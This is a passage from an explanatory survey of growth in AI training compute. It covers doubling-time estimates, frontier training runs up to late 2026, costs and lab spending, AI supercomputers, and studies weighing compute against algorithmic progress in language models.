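| | Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Top 5 language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months |

The studies agree most closely about the years before 2010, which Sevilla and colleagues call the Pre Deep Learning Era. Over 58 years, training compute rose from about 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly in step with Moore's law. The sample is small, and the 90% range for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months, but even doubling every 17 months is much slower than both of their estimates for later years.

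The second period, the Deep Learning Era, has no sharp beginning, because the growth rate of training compute changed without a jump in compute in 2010. The era's estimated growth rate is almost the same whether the fitted trend starts in 2010 or 2012.

The Large-Scale Era is the most doubtful of the three. It began with AlphaGo in late 2015, and training compute in this group doubled every 9.9 months, or grew only 2.3 times a year. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Two years later, Epoch AI stopped treating large-scale models as a separate group and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when released. With newer models such as GPT-4 included, the training compute of frontier models grew 4.2 times a year over a similar period.

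Much of the disagreement comes from two programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They used far more compute than any other system of 2017, most of it to generate training data by playing against themselves. Amodei and Hernandez's series ends near that peak, with AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, while Lyzhov's comparison starts from it. The 2024 analysis leaves both programs out, and including them lowers its estimate of frontier growth after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

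A type of model that starts small can also distort the trend while it catches up. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models in general. Language models started small and caught up with the largest models of any kind around the time of GPT-3 in mid-2020. After that, growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about 5-fold a year.

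Sevilla and Roldán suggest that training compute grew so fast before 2018 because early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, researchers needed large dedicated clusters. Sevilla and Roldán say they are not confident in this explanation, and they place the slowdown between October 2016 and August 2019.

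Training compute at the frontier has grown about 4 to 5 times a year since 2018. For language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Estimates of growth over just a year or two are imprecise. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the 90% range was 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. Reports that scaling has just sped up or stalled usually rely on even less data.

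### If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that cost and physics would eventually limit the trend, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end in the short term. They did not forecast that it would last, but many readers extrapolated it, and their projections were soon far from the actual figures.

In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten times in the three years before. To stay on the "AI and Compute" trend, a run in 2021 would have needed about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 100 times as much as GPT-3, and would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Developers reached that scale only in 2023, with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

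At one doubling every 3.4 months, training compute would have doubled 20 more times between the spring of 2021 and December 2026, growing by a factor of about a million. The largest training run would now take about 3.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. All the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026, some 15 million H100-equivalents, would need about 175 years to complete it at 40% of their peak speed.

Lyzhov's slower rate would also have predicted later growth poorly. If compute had doubled every two years from GPT-3 onward, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, used about 260 times as much.

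### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. By that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. But *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

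Epoch AI's main explanation is that post-training had begun to improve models much more per unit of compute than pre-training. Post-training had typically used about a hundredth as much compute, but with the new reasoning methods, tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. Epoch AI notes that the tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies from test to test.

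That explains how a smaller run could outperform a larger one, but OpenAI could still have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Doing so would have taken more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model, and more high-quality training problems than the company probably had. It was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were better at coding.

Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. On 200,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, it would take nearly five months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve ChatGPT's users and run experiments.

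In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 was an extreme case of this pattern. Over the same period, the trend for the largest runs, at 5 times a year, would have risen 56-fold. State-of-the-art models can fall below this trend because it follows the largest models, which are not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating smaller rivals.

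Epoch AI predicted that the saving would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It did, according to OpenAI, which said when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model came from its largest training run yet (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

### The largest runs known in late 2026

The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. In mid-2026 Epoch's list of findings still had Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. If training compute grows 5 times a year, a record should fall within months, but this one had stood for a year. Growth may have paused, or outsiders may no longer know how much compute the largest runs use. The second is certainly true to some extent, since *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's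 Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

Closed developers disclose only scattered details. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note from Mollick that Willison (2025) quoted. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* names the Texas site where the company trained GPT-5.5. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss Astra's size or architecture but said it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

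That is enough for a rough estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell models, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). (The article's text has 100,000 server racks. At 72 GPUs to a rack that would be 7.2 million GPUs, so Huang must have meant single chips.) Each can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% of peak, which is only a guess, the total would be

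100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, it would be 1.6 × 10²⁷. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the length of the run or the number format, so either figure could easily be off by a factor of three. The site could have supported a larger run. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its capacity in November at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times what 100,000 of these chips provide.

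There is less evidence for Anthropic's models. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) suggests that training Claude Mythos 5, which apparently shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5, took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov based this estimate on the memory and speed of the available hardware and the model size that would make sense for it. The estimate is consistent with the report that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each only if the Mythos and Fable models are exceptions. Otherwise, it is at least 13 times too high.

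Sevilla and Roldán tested their estimated growth rate by projecting from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table repeats this projection with GPT-3 at 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP and adds two later models.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Projection at 4× a year | Projection at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
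| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.8–1.6 × 10²⁷ (rough) | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |

The first two rows are a weak test, because Sevilla and Roldán had fitted their rate to data that included both models. Using only models released before June 2020, they found that training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier ones. At those rates, the largest training run of December 2023 would have used between about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Gemini Ultra falls inside that range, but the upper end is 15 times the lower.

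Grok 4 is close to the slower projection, and Astra is probably somewhat below it. GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020, so growth measured from it looks slower than the trend through the five largest models. Even so, the largest runs may have fallen a little behind a growth rate of 5 times a year since mid-2025. There is too little evidence to say more, since one undisclosed run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would put the frontier back between the two projections.

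The pause seems to have been shorter than some expected. In late 2025, You told Transformer that no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP was likely until 2027. Astra and Mythos 5 may each have reached that total in 2026, though the estimate for Astra includes post-training.

### What the final run leaves out

Training-compute figures exclude the compute a developer uses before the final run to test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that it never releases.

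Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of developers' R&D compute spending goes to final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the estimated training FLOP of each company's released models into dollars, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

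| Company | Research computing, about one year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Estimates for the three companies support the basic finding that final training runs take a minority of the money. They are too few and too uncertain to show whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's final-run share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

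Final runs would account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If chips were twice as busy during final runs as during experiments, a company that spent 10% of its budget on final runs would do 18% of its operations in them.

The share of compute that goes to final training runs evidently changes, so counting only those runs can misstate how fast total compute is growing. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5, its flagship model that year, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

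The compute used to generate training data is also counted inconsistently. AlphaGo Zero's total includes the games it played against itself, but when a large language model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total normally leaves out the compute used to write the text and to train the large model. The more developers rely on such text, the more the published figures understate the compute needed to produce a new model.

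Number formats introduce an error in the other direction, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Developers have moved to shorter formats, so part of the measured growth has been in simpler, less precise operations.

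## Why training compute has grown faster than chips have improved

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has recently grown only about 1.5-fold a year. Developers made up the difference by using more chips and running them for longer, which cost far more.

### Chips, speed, time and utilization

The compute in a training run is the product of four factors:

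training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilization

The table applies this to AlexNet and GPT-4, using the leaked figures for GPT-4.

| Factor | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-4 (2023) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 25,000 | 12,500× |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.6 × 10¹² | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 200× |
| Length of run | 5.5 days | 95 days | 17× |
| Utilization | About a third | About a third | 1× |
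| Total FLOP | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 42 million× |

The number of chips grew far more than their speed, which increased 200-fold. The switch from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores contributed a factor of 16 to that speedup.

Epoch AI did a similar breakdown for the ten largest models at each point since 2018, fitting a separate trend to each of the three factors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

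| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | About 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | About 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | About 27% |

The product of the three rates is 3.65 times a year, but the trend fitted directly to training compute is 4.17 times a year. The gap comes from missing data. A developer may name its chips without saying how many it used or for how long, so each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models. Epoch AI also took only the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and fitted a trend to the results. That trend was 4.27 times a year, which was not statistically significantly different from 4.17.

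Utilization may also have risen, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models have an estimate, too few to tell whether it mattered. Including it would raise 3.65 to 4.0, which is closer to the direct figure, but would also raise 4.27 to 4.7, which is further from it.

The breakdown changes a little with the choice of models and dates. Among the five largest models, the use of more chips accounts for 48% of the growth. If the series starts in 2017, speed per chip grows by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.4. In every version, faster chips account for well under half of the growth.

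### What a training run costs

Training runs used more chips for longer, so chip-hours grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year (1.69 × 1.53). Developers pay for these hours by renting chips or by using up part of the life of chips they own.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost from the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assumed that this value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year as better chips arrive, so for runs of a few months

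hardware cost ≈ value at start × 0.32 × length of run in years

where 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10. They put the price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million. If the chips had been on the market for two years when training began, the hardware would have been worth about $420 million by then, and a 95-day run would have used up $35 million of it. Cottier and colleagues' own estimate, which includes electricity, is $40 million. The purchase price is a better guide to how much money a developer needs up front, and the smaller figure to what one model costs.

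Among 41 models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when released, the cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, costs grew by a factor of about 3 a year. The researchers had to estimate the cost of TPUs because Google doesn't sell them.

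Chips made up only 44% of the average hardware and energy bill, while other server components accounted for 29% and the network between servers for 17%. For four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the researchers also estimated the cost of the whole project, with experiments included. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of that total, and energy for only 2% to 6%.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. This fits its other figures, since spending 3.5 times as much, with 1.49 times the performance per dollar, buys 5.2 times as much compute. The higher rate probably reflects a focus on recent language models, whose compute has grown faster than that of frontier models in general.

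If training costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they would reach about $860 million by September 2026. At 3.5 times a year, they would reach $3.2 billion. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month. If its 100,000 GPUs ran for 90 days at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour (the duration and price are both guesses), the run cost between $430 million and $860 million. That is much closer to the lower projection, though a longer run, or a larger undisclosed one elsewhere, would have cost more.

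### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court in May 2026 that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute that year, according to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Infrastruktur*. Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026) puts the 2017 figure at about $30 million. Spending therefore grew about 2.3 times a year on average over nine years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at roughly three times that of 2025, so growth has sped up recently.

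Anthropic's accounts became public when it filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026. The table combines figures from that filing, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, with earlier figures from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The OpenAI figure for 2025 is an estimate based on press reports.

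| Spending | Earlier period | Later period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all compute, 2025 to 2026 | About $16 billion | About $50 billion (planned) | 3× |
| Anthropic, all compute, 2024 to 2025 | About $2.4 billion | $7.3 billion | 3× |
| Anthropic, all compute, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8× |
| Anthropic, training, research and internal use, same periods | At least $1.2 billion | At least $5.9 billion | 4.9× |

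Anthropic's spending was still rising during 2026. It reached $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, up from an inferred total of about $3.3 billion in the first.

These totals cover more than training. Answering customers' questions accounted for about half of OpenAI's total in 2025 but no more than 27% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. Final training runs account for only a minority of the rest. Hardwareluxx also notes that Brockman's $50 billion could include payments to reserve future capacity. Still, total spending has grown about as fast as Epoch AI estimates training costs have, so developers have not paid for larger runs simply by cutting other spending.

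OpenAI has also disclosed how much electrical power its data centers can draw, which gives a check that does not depend on prices. Capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into the computing power of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. Electrical power tripled each year while computing speed quadrupled, because newer chips do about a third more calculation per watt each year.

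Both companies plan to spend much more. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its long-term compute plan by more than 40% in five months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the new total covers 2026 to 2030. If OpenAI starts from $50 billion in 2026, its spending needs to grow by about 65% a year to reach a total of $856 billion, far less than the current tripling.

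Tom's Hardware values Anthropic's computing contracts at roughly $800 billion, a total that mixes firm minimums with upper limits. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The Korea Times says Anthropic will spend that sum in the coming year, which must be a mistake, since it is 41 times the company's total operating expenses for 2025.

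### AI supercomputers

Higher spending has paid for larger machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 systems built between 2019 and early 2025 and fits trends to those that ranked among the ten fastest when they began operating. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power by a factor of 2.0.

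At the start of the period, the largest machine was Summit, which the US government used for science. By the end, it was Colossus, which xAI built to train its Grok models.

| | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7× |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57× |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | About $200 million | About $7 billion | 35× |
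| Power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 23× |

The cost ratio is probably somewhat too high, because public laboratories often get larger discounts than companies do.

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the shift is too large for incomplete coverage to explain. If anything, the true shift is larger, because companies disclose less about their machines than governments do.

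Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year, while machine speed has grown 2.5 times a year. Pilz and colleagues explain the difference by looking only at company machines and counting the fastest number format each one supports, as developers were moving to shorter formats. On that basis, speed grew 3.0 times a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year, which brings the yearly growth in compute to 4.2 times (3.0 × 1.4). Throughout the period, the largest company machines had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed, so developers were not sustaining the trend by using up idle hardware.

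According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has grown even faster since August 2024, doubling about every seven months, or increasing by a factor of 3.3 a year.

| Date | Largest known AI data center | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
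| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |

The rate comes from ten records up to May 2026, and when Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, the result ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Colossus 2 has kept to the trend. A large site doesn't necessarily mean a large training run, since its owner can divide the chips among many jobs. Colossus 2, for example, serves both Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

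### World capacity, and two growth rates for it

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of these were running. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together had an estimated 6.1 million, under 40% of those running. A leading developer can therefore expand faster than world capacity by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI did this in 2025, when its computing power quadrupled while the world's tripled.

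Epoch AI has published two estimates of growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. In January 2026 it estimated 3.3 times a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, based on sales since 2022. Its October estimate was 2.5 times a year, based on a period that starts in 2024 and so leaves out the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT. Although the January headline referred to global computing capacity, neither estimate measures growth in the total computing power in existence.

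Growth was already slowing in the quarterly estimates behind the January figure. Sales of Nvidia and Google chips grew 5.9-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2024, and sales by all the makers in the database then grew 2.6-fold a year until the third quarter of 2025.

Total capacity can grow faster than sales for a while after such a rush. Suppose manufacturers sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 6 in the second and 15 in the third. Sales grow 2.5-fold in the third year, but the total grows 3.1-fold, from 7 to 22. Something similar happened in 2025, when the world total tripled although sales grew 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total's growth rate will approach it. The better figure for how fast the supply of new chips is growing now is 2.5 times a year.

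### How much came from chips and how much from money

Dividing the growth in computing power by the growth in spending gives the growth that came from cheaper computation. The share due to spending in the table is calculated on a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier breakdown. The 1.7 in the last row is the growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth in spending per year | Share due to spending |
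|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model runs | 5× | 3.5× | 78% |
| Ten largest runs of any kind | 4.2× | 2.4× | 61% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 1.9× | 70% |
| AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5× | 1.7× | 58% |

The shares are approximate because the two rates in each row don't always cover the same years, and the cloud companies' spending includes buildings and ordinary servers. But spending accounts for a larger share than cheaper computation in all four rows. Pilz and colleagues reach the same conclusion for supercomputers. They describe a cycle in which better models brought in users and investors, whose money paid for the next machines.

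Getting more speed per dollar from chips still made this spending worthwhile. If OpenAI spent its whole $50 billion on Nvidia's GB300s, it would get as much speed as about $1.85 trillion would buy in P100s, Nvidia's 2016 chips. That is 37 times as much money, and more than any company could have raised.

Chip progress can't explain why training compute began growing faster around 2010. Before then, training compute had grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, the same rate at which chip performance per dollar has grown since 2023, so better chips could account for nearly all of the old trend. Part of the early acceleration came from a one-time switch to GPUs. Since then, most of the growth beyond the old rate has come from developers paying for more chips and longer training runs.

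## How much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms

Training compute grew about 42 million-fold between AlexNet and GPT-4. Over the same years, researchers found better ways to design and train networks, so each operation achieved more.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument for the importance of computing power comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The argument has four steps:

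1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
2. Researchers usually plan as if the amount were fixed. They improve their programs by building in what people know about the problem, which works in the short run.
3. The built-in knowledge eventually stops helping. It also complicates the programs, which makes it harder for them to use extra computation.
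4. Search (trying many possibilities) and learning keep improving as computation grows, so programs that rely on them overtake the others.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with deep search while most chess researchers were trying to capture human understanding of the game, and Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and other features.

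The first step of Sutton's argument now understates the growth in compute, which has come more from larger budgets than from cheaper chips. The argument depends only on compute growing, whatever the cause.

The scientist Michael Nielsen objects that Deep Blue also relied on much chess knowledge. It judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of them based on experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature, which Deep Blue's designers called critical in the second game against Kasparov, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn might soon capture an enemy pawn. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, as Sutton would predict, but Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so his lesson gives little help to someone choosing a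 method today.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people still design the systems that search and learn. As *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarizes the point, these methods needed human ingenuity to succeed at all. Sutton partly concedes this in his essay when he says that modern vision networks still use convolution. Convolution builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Nielsen also quotes a physicist who says some problems in particle physics are almost hopeless for a neural network unless its design includes the known symmetries.

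These objections limit Sutton's lesson but don't refute it. Built-in knowledge seems to last when people can state it exactly, as with a symmetry, but not when they can't, as with the meaning of a sentence. Sutton claimed that the algorithms that last are those that make good use of more computation, not that algorithms don't matter. Researchers have since tested his claim for language models.

### Measuring algorithms in units of compute

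The usual measure of a better algorithm is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 8 × 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10²², the gain is 4. If the developer also uses ten times as much compute, the "effective compute" rises 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm accounts for 38% of that rise (log 4 ÷ log 40) and the extra compute for 62%.

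In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer image classifiers until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. The 2019 network made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and did half as much arithmetic on each pass.

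The 44-fold figure depends on details of the training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. But Hernandez and Brown think 44 is probably too low as a measure of all algorithmic progress, because it leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible. Progress in machine translation was faster, with a 61-fold gain in three years.

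"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" multiplies a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute used for the largest training runs, to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in compute accounts for about 80% of that increase.

### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

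*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. It starts from the scaling law that relates loss to model size and training data, and assumes that better algorithms make each parameter and token more effective by a fixed percentage every year. It then estimates those percentages by fitting the law to results from the 231 models.

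By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, this made training about 22,000 times more efficient. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in the models' predictions among the factors behind it. For each factor, they calculated how much adding it helps, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. The table gives two totals from their results, one for model size and data and one for how efficiently models use them.

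| Comparison | Larger models and more data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network of 2012 to LSTM of 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network of 2012 to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM of 2016 to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer of 2018 to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

An LSTM is an older type of language network that processes text in order and keeps a memory of what came before. The share of progress due to algorithms fell over time, probably because developers increased compute so quickly.

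The gain of 22,000 comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years. Ho and colleagues did not see a gain that large, or even one of 10,000, anywhere in their data. They warned that some innovations might help only at large scale, in which case modern methods would not let a tiny model match a large one.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) criticizes the assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms at a given time. Developers choose how much data and compute to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms use less data, the fitted model underestimates the value of data and attributes too much improvement to the passage of time. If they use more, the bias is reversed. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated as anything from 16.5% to 93% at moderate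 correlations.

Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed suggest that the estimated rate of progress is biased upward. They give a data exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill's first guess is that the estimate is about nine times too high. With that correction, the halving time would increase from eight months to six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would fall to about 3-fold. A gain that small is hard to believe given the 61-fold gain in translation, and Whitfill notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The criticism shows that the original estimate is unreliable but doesn't provide a better one.

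Anson Ho accepted much of this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is now that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. This includes gains from better data and post-training as well as algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall by tracking the models that reach each level of ability with the least compute. Estimates this high may partly reflect small models that learned from the output of larger ones, because the larger models' compute isn't counted.

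### Where the gains came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. The figures here come from the paper's revised version.

Researchers took a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network then needed. The largest gain from any single component, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a suitable range. A better rule for adjusting the weights gave 1.67-fold, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold.

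The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gives a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than it did in a Model T. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which send each token through only part of the network) raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

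They found a possible explanation when they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The loss above its floor fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore cut this excess loss by 19% for the transformer but only 14% for the LSTM. To match the transformer's improvement from a tenfold increase in compute, the LSTM would need about a 24-fold increase, so the transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. By contrast, a transformer with four of its newer components replaced by older ones improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one.

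Gundlach and colleagues then extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They used a formula to calculate the gain from Chinchilla scaling, which balances model size and data better, and added that gain.

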